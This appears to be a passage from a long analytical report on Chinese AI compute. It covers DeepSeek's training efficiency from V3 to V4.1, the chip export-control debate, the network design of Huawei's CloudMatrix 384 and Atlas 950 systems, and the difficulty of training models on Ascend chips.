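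The slow links between chips were the hardest constraint to work around. The H800's links within a server carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. The model's experts are on different chips, so tokens have to travel to them and back, and DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the computing itself. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, processes two batches of text at once, so that the chips compute on one while the other's data is in transit. The router also sends each token to at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network between servers once for each destination server, and the faster links inside that server then pass it to the right chips.

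Dividing Epoch's compute estimate by the chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is a sixth of the H800's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and a third of its 16-bit peak, which is typical for a large training run. DeepSeek's engineers therefore got roughly normal output from weakened chips.

### How far V3 was ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's table lists no capability score for the original V3 of December 2024, only for an updated version from March 2025.

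| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 (speculative) | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 |

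V3 used a sixth of GPT-4's compute and scores 11 points higher. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 100 times as much compute as V3 but scores only two points higher, and the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. Another Epoch AI table lists 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, which would make the ratio 135. However, the comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency because Grok 3 scores unusually low for its compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as Grok 3, scores three points higher than Grok 3 with a tenth of the compute, although it had the advantage of being able to reason before answering.

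Part of V3's compute saving was to be expected by then. To match GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute 21 months later, methods had to improve 2.8-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Only the 11 extra points exceed this trend.

If the frontier's recent gain of 14 points a year reflects 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, 11 points correspond to roughly eight times more effective compute. Multiplying this by the sixfold saving gives a factor of about 50 over the two years between GPT-4 and the updated V3, or about sevenfold a year. The true rate may be higher, because the frontier rose more slowly before September 2024, so each point then represented more compute.

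V3 was a very good result for its date, but it didn't break with the trend. A sevenfold yearly gain is more than double the usual estimate for pre-training, though it is close to the sixfold in the Rosetta Stone paper and well below MIRI's figures for catching up. V3 was catching up with models that had been out for months; DeepSeek itself claimed performance comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So SemiAnalysis was not surprised that V3 could beat GPT-4o, released in May 2024, with less compute.

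DeepSeek had already used its mixture-of-experts design and the compressed cache in DeepSeek-V2. V3 added the balancing method, an objective that makes the model predict more than one token ahead, DualPipe, and 8-bit training at a scale where DeepSeek says nobody had shown it to work. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* reports the sceptics' view that supercomputing engineers had long done this kind of optimisation, but still rates V3 as extremely good for the compute it used.

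DeepSeek could develop all this with few chips because its tests used little compute. Zhao and colleagues describe trying each technique extensively on small models, tuning it briefly at larger scale, and combining everything in one full run. DeepSeek tested the 8-bit method, for example, on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind each of 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. He nevertheless concludes that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is some evidence for the optimistic answer to the previous section's question about experiments, at least for methods that a developer can test at small scale.

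### R1: reasoning at small extra cost

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. It had trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths or programming exercise, many times over. A program marks the attempts, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek's algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation*, judges each attempt against the others at the same problem:

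advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two attempts out of eight are correct, those two have a positive advantage and the other six a negative one. Comparing attempts in this way means the developer doesn't need the second large network that older methods required to predict the rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports small training costs. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version that learned to reason without worked examples, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or about $300,000 at the rental price assumed for V3, which adds 5% to V3's cost. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 implies a larger but still modest increase of 18%, measured in operations. Neither figure includes the preparatory experiments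 on a 30-billion-parameter model.

For that money, R1 scored three points higher than even the updated V3. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model and scored less than two points below o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days after R1.

Followers can easily catch up on a new method like this while everyone still spends little on it. At that stage, the lag depends on the compute ratio for the new kind of training, not the ratio between the companies' total resources, and a few hundred chips may be enough to bring it close to 1. When R = 1, the lag formula leaves only the delay in learning the method. OpenAI had shortened this delay by showing that the approach worked, even though it didn't publish how. Early improvements are also cheap, since almost any developer can afford to raise spending from $300,000 to $3 million, while very few can afford to go from $300 million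 to $3 billion. Once the leaders have scaled the method up, the follower's shortage of chips matters again.

Spending on post-training rose, including at DeepSeek. For V3.2, in December 2025, post-training cost more than 10% as much as pre-training, according to *DeepSeek V4*, an independent technical comparison of the company's models.

### The dispute over chip controls

According to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, within weeks of R1's release Liang had become the face of China's technology industry and its hope of overcoming American export controls. Some argued that if 2,048 weakened chips and $5.6 million were enough to rival the best closed models, withholding chips could not keep China from the frontier and might even push Chinese engineers towards better methods. V3's design gives some support to this last point, because DeepSeek sent each token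 to at most four servers to suit the H800's links.

The main reply was that V3 was trained on good Nvidia chips. Export rules had reduced the speed of the H800's links to other chips but not its speed in the arithmetic used for training, and the United States allowed its sale to China until October 2023. SemiAnalysis says this delay in tightening the controls was key to DeepSeek's large stock of chips. It estimated the stock at around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions. DeepSeek has not confirmed that number. If it is right, the V3 run used about 4% of the chips available to the company, which could use the rest for experiments and for running models.

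In the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said that the bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. The hardware paper by Zhao and colleagues, which Liang co-wrote, reports that DeepSeek had designed its network for up to 16,384 chips but deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

The replies are convincing about the controls. V3 used chips that had been legal to buy, so it could not show how well a company would do without them. Better methods also multiply the effect of whatever compute a developer has, so DeepSeek's efficiency made additional chips more valuable to it. But V3 did refute the belief that only a company with an enormous training run could come within months of the frontier.

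### From V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek's training compute hardly grew during 2025. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all reused V3's design. Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose from 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 to 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2, while DeepSeek's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose eight points between March and December. Better training methods account for only part of that gain.

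DeepSeek released its next generation of models in April 2026. The table's compute figures for V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash are calculated at six operations per active parameter per training token, a formula that reproduces Epoch's estimate for V4-Pro.

| Model | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.4 × 10^24 |
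| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro came 16 months after V3 and took almost three times as much compute to train. That is growth of 2.2 times a year, compared with the usual estimates of four to five times a year for leading models. V4-Pro still used less than half as much compute as GPT-4 had three years earlier. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek places the model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

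The extra compute mostly improved the model's factual knowledge. V4-Pro's base model (the model before post-training) correctly answers 55% of the questions in a test of short factual recall, compared with 30% for V4-Flash, which used a quarter of the compute. Their scores on a broad set of reasoning problems differ by less than a point.

V4's most important savings are on long texts. A model normally uses every earlier token to compute each new one, so both the computation and the KV cache grow with the length of the text. V4 alternates between two kinds of layer. One compresses the cache to a quarter of its length and uses only the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Both also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the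 cache that V3.2 needs.

DeepSeek also refined its method of overlapping communication with computation. It calculates that in V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster links would add little benefit.

V4.1-Flash goes further. Its layers share cache entries and store them in 4 bits, which reduces the main part of the cache to 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's. The model also uses only half its active parameters, eight billion, while reading a prompt. These techniques save chips and high-bandwidth memory mainly when the model is running, which is when AI agents with long sessions use most of them. They also reduce the hardware needed for reinforcement learning, which requires the model to write many attempts.

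Training also became more efficient. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports that the new base model is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding in its own tests. By the estimates in the table, the new model came five months later and took less than half the compute, again a gain in efficiency of about sevenfold a year. DeepSeek attributes the result partly to better training data and says that post-training used no new algorithms, only more and better data and tasks. This fits Epoch AI's view that data accounts for much of what looks like algorithmic progress.

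Continued efficiency gains did not keep DeepSeek ahead, even within China. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that the company lost talent and its lead over Chinese rivals, and that a training run probably failed and delayed V4 by months. ChinaTalk blames this partly on the pressure to prove that Chinese-made chips were good enough.

Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers. American officials also allege that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H100. DeepSeek disclosed which chips it used to train V3, but not V4. If the allegation is true, V4 is weaker evidence than V3 for the importance of algorithms, because part of its quality would come from chips that the export controls were meant to keep out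 of China.

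## CloudMatrix 384: joining many weaker chips with optical links

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips that computed well but had slow links to one another. Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip, by contrast, does only about a third as much arithmetic as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but Huawei also makes network equipment and has decades of experience connecting machines. In March 2025, it launched a system that links 384 of these chips so closely that software can treat them as one computer. Huawei sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. CloudMatrix 384 is the cloud service that runs on it, but most writers use that name for both.

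Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, explained this approach in a keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). He said he expects mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei has to get its computing power from the design of whole systems.

A better network can increase training compute only by raising utilisation, which limits how much it can help. The V3 run reached about a third of its chips' 16-bit peak, so even a network with no delays could at most have tripled its output. Tripling output would only reduce a sixteenfold shortage of compute to just over fivefold.

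### How 384 chips share one network

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Twelve of the system's 16 racks hold four servers each. The other four racks hold only switches, which pass data from one link to another. Each server contains eight 910C chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Each switch chip in a server belongs to a different network, called a plane, and every 910C has links to all seven planes.

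In each plane, a second tier of 16 switch chips in the switch racks connects the servers. Each of these chips has 48 ports, one for every server. Each switch inside a server has 16 uplinks, one to every second-tier switch in its plane. A message to another server goes up to the second tier and straight back down, by any of 112 possible routes (7 planes × 16 switches).

The network is *non-blocking*, which means that all the chips can send at full speed at the same time, wherever their data is going. For this to work, a server's uplinks must be able to carry everything that its chips can send. Each 910C can send about 392 gigabytes a second, so each uplink needs a capacity of 28:

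8 chips × 392 GB/s = 3,136 GB/s = 7 switches × 16 uplinks × 28 GB/s

If the system had half as many uplinks, its chips could send at full speed only when at least half of their traffic stayed inside the server. Zuo and colleagues report that in the actual system, traffic between servers loses less than 3% of its bandwidth and takes less than a microsecond longer than traffic within a server. The scale-up domain therefore covers all 384 chips, compared with eight in each of DeepSeek's H800 servers. A separate, slower network links the system to others.

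The switch ports also limit the system to 48 servers of eight chips each, or 384 chips. A larger non-blocking network would need either switches with more ports or a third tier of switches that also carries the full traffic of every chip.

### Why the links are optical

Electrical signals weaken as they travel along a copper cable, and faster signals can cover less distance. According to Xu, copper can connect two cabinets at most. In CloudMatrix, every server needs a link to every second-tier switch, so cables must run from all 12 server racks to all four switch racks. Huawei uses optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end that converts electrical signals to light or back. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), counts 6,912 transceivers of 400 gigabits a second each, the vast majority in the scale-up network.

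Sources disagree about whether the links inside a rack are copper or optical. Patel and colleagues describe the system as "0% Copper". Epoch AI writes that Huawei used copper within racks and optical links between them, although its table lists the network as optical.

Huawei's wiring plan strongly suggests that practically all traffic between servers is optical, and that the copper in Epoch's description is only the short wiring inside a server. Two servers in the same rack have no direct link and reach each other through the switch racks. The only scale-up links that stay inside a server rack connect the chips and switches of a single server, where copper wiring on the circuit board is normal. The number of transceivers supports this. Patel and colleagues give 14 per chip, which makes seven optical links if half of them are at each end. At 400 gigabits a second each, seven links carry 350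 gigabytes a second, almost all that a 910C can send.

### The comparison with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72

Nvidia's competing product, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell chips in one rack, close enough together to use copper cables. The table's ratios for computing, memory and power come from Patel and colleagues or follow from their figures. The kilowatt values are approximate.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
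|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 300 petaFLOP/s | about 180 petaFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49 TB | about 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | about 580 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.4 |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 140 kW | 4.1 |

A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of one H100, so the Huawei system has the peak speed of about 300 H100s. Seven such systems would match the peak speed of the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3.

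CloudMatrix has higher totals than Nvidia's rack because it has more than five times as many chips. It draws 4.1 times the power to do 1.7 times the arithmetic, so it uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation.

CloudMatrix's links are slower than those in Nvidia's rack but faster relative to its computing speed, at about 0.5 terabytes a second for each petaFLOP/s compared with 0.36. DeepSeek estimates that for V4-Pro, a link of 392 gigabytes a second is enough for 2.4 petaFLOP/s, and a 910C reaches only about 1.5 even in 8-bit arithmetic. With models of this kind, the 910C should therefore rarely have to wait for its links if the software uses them well.

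### What it costs to compensate for weak chips

The extra electricity is affordable. A CloudMatrix 384 that draws 560 kilowatts all year uses 4.9 million kilowatt-hours, which costs $490,000 at an assumed price of 10 cents each. An Nvidia system with the same peak speed would use about $200,000 worth, so the CloudMatrix costs roughly $300,000 more a year to power. That is about 4% of the price of its 384 chips, which would cost $7.7 million at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for a newer Ascend model. Cheaper electricity would reduce the extra cost further.

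The availability of power matters more than its price. American developers often struggle to get enough electricity for a site, so wasting energy means running fewer chips there. Patel and colleagues note that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has. A less efficient system therefore raises a Chinese operator's electricity bill but doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of computing it can do.

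More electricity cannot replace the memory and chips the system needs. For each unit of arithmetic, CloudMatrix uses more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's rack, and this memory is scarce in China. The system also depended on foreign suppliers. Patel and colleagues report that every 910C that outside investigators had examined contained silicon made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and that most of the memory came from South Korea.

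The thousands of transceivers also add maintenance work. If one in a hundred failed each year, technicians would replace one about every five days. In 2022 Nvidia designed a similar system, the DGX H100 NVL256, to join 256 chips through optical links and two tiers of switches. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia dropped it because the transceivers and the second tier made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted these drawbacks because it had no chip strong enough to make a 72-chip system competitive.

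Huawei has had to write software that copes with failures. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), a paper by the company's engineers, describes constant checks for hung processes and broken links. At first, the software recovered by restarting a whole cluster. Later versions can restart separate parts of the service, or recompute only the tokens that a brief network fault affected.

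The system also takes up a lot of floor space. Its 16 racks average about 19 petaFLOP/s each, roughly a tenth as much as Nvidia's single rack.

### Results from running DeepSeek-R1

The best public evidence that the network works comes from two Huawei papers on running models, which happens in two stages. In *prefill*, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which is mostly arithmetic. In *decode*, they generate the answer one token at a time and must read the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory at each step, so memory speed matters more.

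Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the AI cloud company SiliconFlow, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix system, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They converted the model to 8-bit integers because the 910C doesn't support the 8-bit format DeepSeek used to train it. The converted model scored about the same on 16 benchmarks as DeepSeek's own service. The table compares its speed, in tokens per second per chip, with published results for Nvidia chips. SGLang is a widely used program for running models.

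| System | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's average in service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 |

Zuo and colleagues tested with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and allowed up to 50 milliseconds for each token of the answer. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, decode dropped to 538 tokens a second. The decode results for CloudMatrix and SGLang assume that a technique for guessing one token ahead succeeds 70% of the time. The higher prefill figure in the paper's abstract, 6,688 tokens a second, is a projection that assumes the work is divided perfectly evenly among the experts.

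"Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384" claims better efficiency than Nvidia's chips, measured as tokens per unit of peak arithmetic speed. In decode, CloudMatrix gets 1.29 tokens a second per teraFLOP/s (10^12 operations a second) and the H100 gets 1.10. This measure favors the 910C, because decode depends largely on memory and the 910C's memory is nearly as fast as the H100's (3.2 terabytes a second against about 3.35). Based on memory speed, the two chips should perform roughly equally, and the 910C produces 89% as many tokens per second as the H100. In prefill, where arithmetic matters more, CloudMatrix in its default setting beats SGLang on efficiency but doesn't beat DeepSeek's test profile.

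The communication tests measure the network more directly. With 256 participants, sending tokens out to their experts took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 194 on H800s, and collecting the results took 149 compared with 360. DeepSeek hides such delays by processing two batches at once. This speeds up decode by only 6–9% on CloudMatrix, compared with the 35% that Zuo and colleagues cite for H100 clusters, because the fast network leaves less waiting time to hide.

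But Huawei's software had not yet made full use of the network. Each 910C has two dies (pieces of silicon), and each die can send 196 gigabytes a second. When tokens were sent to experts on 256 dies, the measured rate was only 54 gigabytes a second per die.

The Model-as-a-Service paper reports a higher decode speed of 2,400 tokens a second per chip, again at about 50 milliseconds per token and in a configuration chosen for peak output. Huawei's commercial service, which runs models including DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen, usually aims for 35 milliseconds. Older Ascend chips outside CloudMatrix handle some of the prefill, but decode, which benefits most from the fast network, runs only on CloudMatrix.

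These results make it credible that Huawei's system runs large mixture-of-experts models well, but they come from Huawei and compare the system with Nvidia's previous generation instead of the GB200 NVL72. Neither paper measures training, which requires chips to work in step for weeks and can halt when one fails.

### The Atlas 950 and its layers of links

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed to link up to 8,192 chips, 21 times as many as CloudMatrix. Xu announced it in September 2025, and it is due in the fourth quarter of 2026. Each chip, an Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. A full system has a peak speed of 8 exaFLOP/s (8,000 petaFLOP/s) at that precision and takes up 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres of floor space.

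A non-blocking network of this size would need a very large number of switches and transceivers. According to Epoch AI, Huawei instead arranges the links in layers. Each cabinet connects 64 chips, each pod connects 16 cabinets (1,024 chips), and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have the shortest and fastest connections, while traffic between pods shares links that may be congested.

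This changes what the bandwidth figure means. Xu says each chip has 2 terabytes a second of bandwidth, which Epoch takes to mean one in each direction. The one-way figure is the chip's *injection bandwidth*, the rate at which it can send data into the network. In CloudMatrix, data can reach any part of the system at the full injection rate, but that may not be true in the Atlas 950. For example, if the links leaving a pod could carry only a quarter of what its 1,024 chips can send, and every chip sent data to another pod at the same time, each would get 0.25 terabytes a second. Huawei has not published the real fraction.

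The layers do little harm if the heaviest traffic stays local. The amount of traffic depends on how developers divide a large model's work. Splitting single calculations or spreading experts across chips causes heavy traffic. Giving each group of chips its own share of the training data causes much less, because the groups exchange only their combined results. A developer could therefore keep each copy of a model within one pod and use the slower links between pods for those exchanges.

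Mixture-of-experts models suit the design best. Spreading the experts over many chips lets each chip store and run only a few, which helps to make up for its low speed. In Zuo and colleagues' test, each die held exactly one expert. Epoch adds that the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links, because the messages between experts are mostly tiny. Huawei reports that 96% of them are two bytes long. Bandwidth still matters, though, because the larger messages probably carry most of the data.

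Few current jobs need 8,192 closely linked chips. Zuo and colleagues simulated future demand using records of real jobs. In the cases they report, the groups of chips that had to sit in one system averaged only 10 or 11 chips. Larger systems still helped, because jobs of different sizes fit into them with fewer chips left over. When groups averaged about ten chips, a 384-chip system could allocate more than 94% of its chips, compared with less than 91% for a 224-chip system. Zuo and colleagues also expect future models to need larger groups.

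### Whether the Atlas 950 has shipped

Huawei has shown a smaller version. The system it brought to a Shanghai conference in July had 1,024 chips, according to Zhang, Li and Zheng's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026). In September, Huawei said the Ascend 950 SuperPoD had entered large-scale commercial use. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), the state newspaper article that reports this, doesn't give the size of the systems. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Huawei again planned to show 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets at an October conference in Jinan.

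NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) reports sales of more than 1,000 Atlas 950 systems, but it looks like it confuses them with older systems. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the same number for systems with the older 910C chip. Even in the small version, a thousand Atlas 950s would need more than a million chips, which is almost the total number of Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

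The 1,024-chip version exists and may well be in commercial use, but by the beginning of October 2026 there was no report of a delivered system with all 8,192 chips. The difference matters because 1,024 chips make up a single pod, which does not need the top layer of switches, the part of the network whose performance is most in doubt.

### Huawei's claim to the most powerful system

Xu was confident that the Atlas 950 would remain the world's most powerful SuperPoD for years. By his figures, it has 6.7 times the computing power, 15 times the memory and 62 times the interconnect bandwidth of Nvidia's planned NVL144 (since renamed NVL72), a rack of 72 next-generation Rubin chips.

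The computing power comparison is between 160 Huawei cabinets and one Nvidia rack. Seven Nvidia racks would match the cabinets' peak speed, although they would not form a single scale-up domain. By Xu's ratio, one rack equals about 1,220 Ascend 950DT chips, so its peak speed is higher than that of the 1,024-chip version Huawei has shown.

The bandwidth ratio is misleading because it divides how much data Huawei's chips can send into their network by how much Nvidia's chips can exchange with any other chip in the rack. Per chip, Nvidia's links are faster, at 3.6 terabytes a second in both directions combined, compared with 2 for Huawei's.

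Xu also left out Google, whose pods of Ironwood chips are larger. According to Epoch AI, each pod connects 9,216 chips, and its performance, too, depends on which chips exchange data. Each Ironwood chip is rated at more than four times the speed of an Ascend 950DT in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's pods weaken Huawei's claim to the most powerful system, but they also show that a very large network can be useful without being non-blocking.

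Epoch mainly objects that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge the network. These include the bandwidth between any two chips and the *bisection bandwidth*, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. A non-blocking Atlas 950 would need a bisection bandwidth of about 4,100 terabytes a second in each direction, since the 4,096 chips in each half would each send one terabyte a second. Without the actual bisection bandwidth, nobody outside Huawei can tell how much speed a job loses when it spreads across the whole system.

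Huawei's own forecast suggests some loss of efficiency. Xu promised 17 times the training speed of the 384-chip system, but peak speed rises about 27-fold, from 300 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic to 8,000 in 8-bit. The share of peak speed that the new system uses in training would therefore be about a third lower. The network may not be the only cause, because training software cannot do every step in 8-bit arithmetic. Even so, the forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that 8,192 chips work like a single computer.

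Epoch considers large systems arguably Huawei's most competitive area, but finds too little evidence from real use to assume that these systems make up for the weakness of the chips. That seems right. The CloudMatrix results justify taking Huawei's network engineering seriously, but they come from a non-blocking network, which the full Atlas 950 will not have.

Huawei has already changed its plans for the system after that. In 2025, Xu announced an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with up to 15,488 chips for late 2027. When Huawei presented the system in September 2026, it introduced near-packaged optics, which save energy by converting signals to light right beside the processor. NDTV Profit reports that this technology would let a SuperPoD connect up to 4,000 processors, about a quarter of the earlier number. It is unclear whether 4,000 is the new maximum or only the size of one layer in a larger system.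 The Ascend 960 training chip is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

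## Training large models on Huawei chips

Huawei's published results for CloudMatrix 384 come from running DeepSeek-R1, a model that had already been trained. Ascend chips can ease China's shortage of training compute only if developers can also train new models on them, which is harder.

If a chip fails while serving a model, the operator loses a few answers and sends the next requests to other chips, because users' requests are independent. In training, thousands of chips work on a single model. At the end of each step they combine their results and update the parameters, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. A failed chip usually stops the whole run, which restarts from its last saved copy. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 would have four or five failures a day. The first steps after a restart are also slow. *Beam Model Technical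 Report* (2026), which describes training on Nvidia's B300 chips, reports 21% utilisation in steady running but 18% with those slow steps included.

Each token also takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as in serving. Both run a forward pass through the model, but training adds a backward pass, which takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and calculates how each parameter should change (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The chips have to store intermediate results from the forward pass, or recompute them, for the backward pass.

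### How a training run loses time

Engineers calculate utilisation from the speed at which a cluster gets through text:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token / combined peak speed of the chips

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40% and warns that the rate falls as models and clusters grow. A Huawei paper, *Pangu Ultra* (2025), describes one run in enough detail to show why. Huawei trained the 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips. The eight chips in a server split the calculations within each layer, because this work needs the fastest links. Eight servers hold successive groups of layers, and each server passes its results to the next. The cluster contains 128 copies of this 64-chip arrangement, and each copy trains on different text.

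On a production line, the last server has nothing to do until the first batch reaches it. With p servers in the line and n batches per step, the idle share of the time is

idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

For most of the run, a step covered 2,048 sequences of text, or 16 per copy. With eight servers in the line, the idle share is 7/23, or about 30%. Huawei reduced it to 6.8% by giving each chip six thin slices of the model instead of one thick slice, so work reaches the end of the line sooner. In the formula, this multiplies n by six.

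With twice as many chips and the same amount of text per step, each copy would get only eight sequences, and the idle share would rise to almost 13% even with the thin slices. Developers can put more text into each step, but beyond a certain size the extra text improves the model less.

### CANN and CUDA

Developers usually write models in a general framework such as PyTorch. A lower layer of software then turns each operation into *kernels*, small programs that run on the chip, and manages communication between chips. Nvidia's version of this layer is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN.

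*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) dates CANN to 2019, twelve years after CUDA, though a later analysis by Epoch AI dates it to 2018. CUDA has a large community of users, extensive documentation and close integration with the main frameworks. Developers often complain that CANN crashes frequently and is poorly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training code from CUDA and keep it running.

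Some faults are harder to notice than a crash. If two software layers round numbers differently or add them in a different order, small errors can build up until a model stops learning properly. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how, as China Telecom and Huawei prepared for a run on thousands of chips, the loss on one type of hardware moved well away from the loss on another. The first forward pass gave the same result on both, so the engineers looked at the backward pass and compared the stored numbers. They found that the frameworks applied weight decay, which slightly shrinks the parameters at each step, in different ways.

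Epoch AI thinks CANN could become competitive with CUDA. Nvidia improves CUDA partly by fixing problems that frontier developers run into, and Huawei could improve CANN the same way now that export controls push Chinese developers towards Ascend chips. For now, Epoch AI considers CANN years behind, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

In September 2026, DeepSeek presented tools for programming Huawei's Ascend chips in TileLang, a language for writing kernels that also works with chips from Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Huawei tuned the tools on a system of 128 Ascend 950s. Writing kernels in TileLang should make it easier for developers to switch between chips, but Expansión cautions that this doesn't mean Ascend has displaced CUDA.

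### Huawei's Pangu models

According to Blablová and Rahman, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, was the first large language model reported to have been trained entirely on Chinese hardware. More than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in their data from 2017 to 2024 used Western chips.

The most detailed accounts of full pre-training on Ascend come from Huawei itself. Pangu Ultra, from April 2025, is a *dense* model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and half as much as GPT-4. Utilisation was about 43% after changes to the pipeline, and rose above 52% once Huawei had merged small kernels into larger ones and overlapped communication with computation.

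In Huawei's own tests, three months after DeepSeek-R1's release, the finished Pangu Ultra scored slightly higher than R1 in mathematics and science, but it took nearly three times as much compute. Before post-training, Pangu Ultra trailed DeepSeek-V3 in most of the coding tests.

A utilisation of 52% is high for any chip, and Huawei reached it without CloudMatrix. The links between servers carried only 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second per chip, about a sixteenth of what a 910C can send in CloudMatrix. But high utilisation is easier to reach with dense models, because they consist mostly of large, regular matrix multiplications and don't have to send tokens between experts.

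*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), published a month later, covers a harder case, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. Huawei's first set-up reached a utilisation of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips, and the improved one reached 30.0% on about 6,000. Traffic between experts, a shortage of memory, and experts that received too many tokens had kept utilisation low. Huawei's engineers moved most of the expert traffic onto the fast links inside each server, stored some intermediate results in the servers' CPU memory, and moved busy experts between chips during the run.

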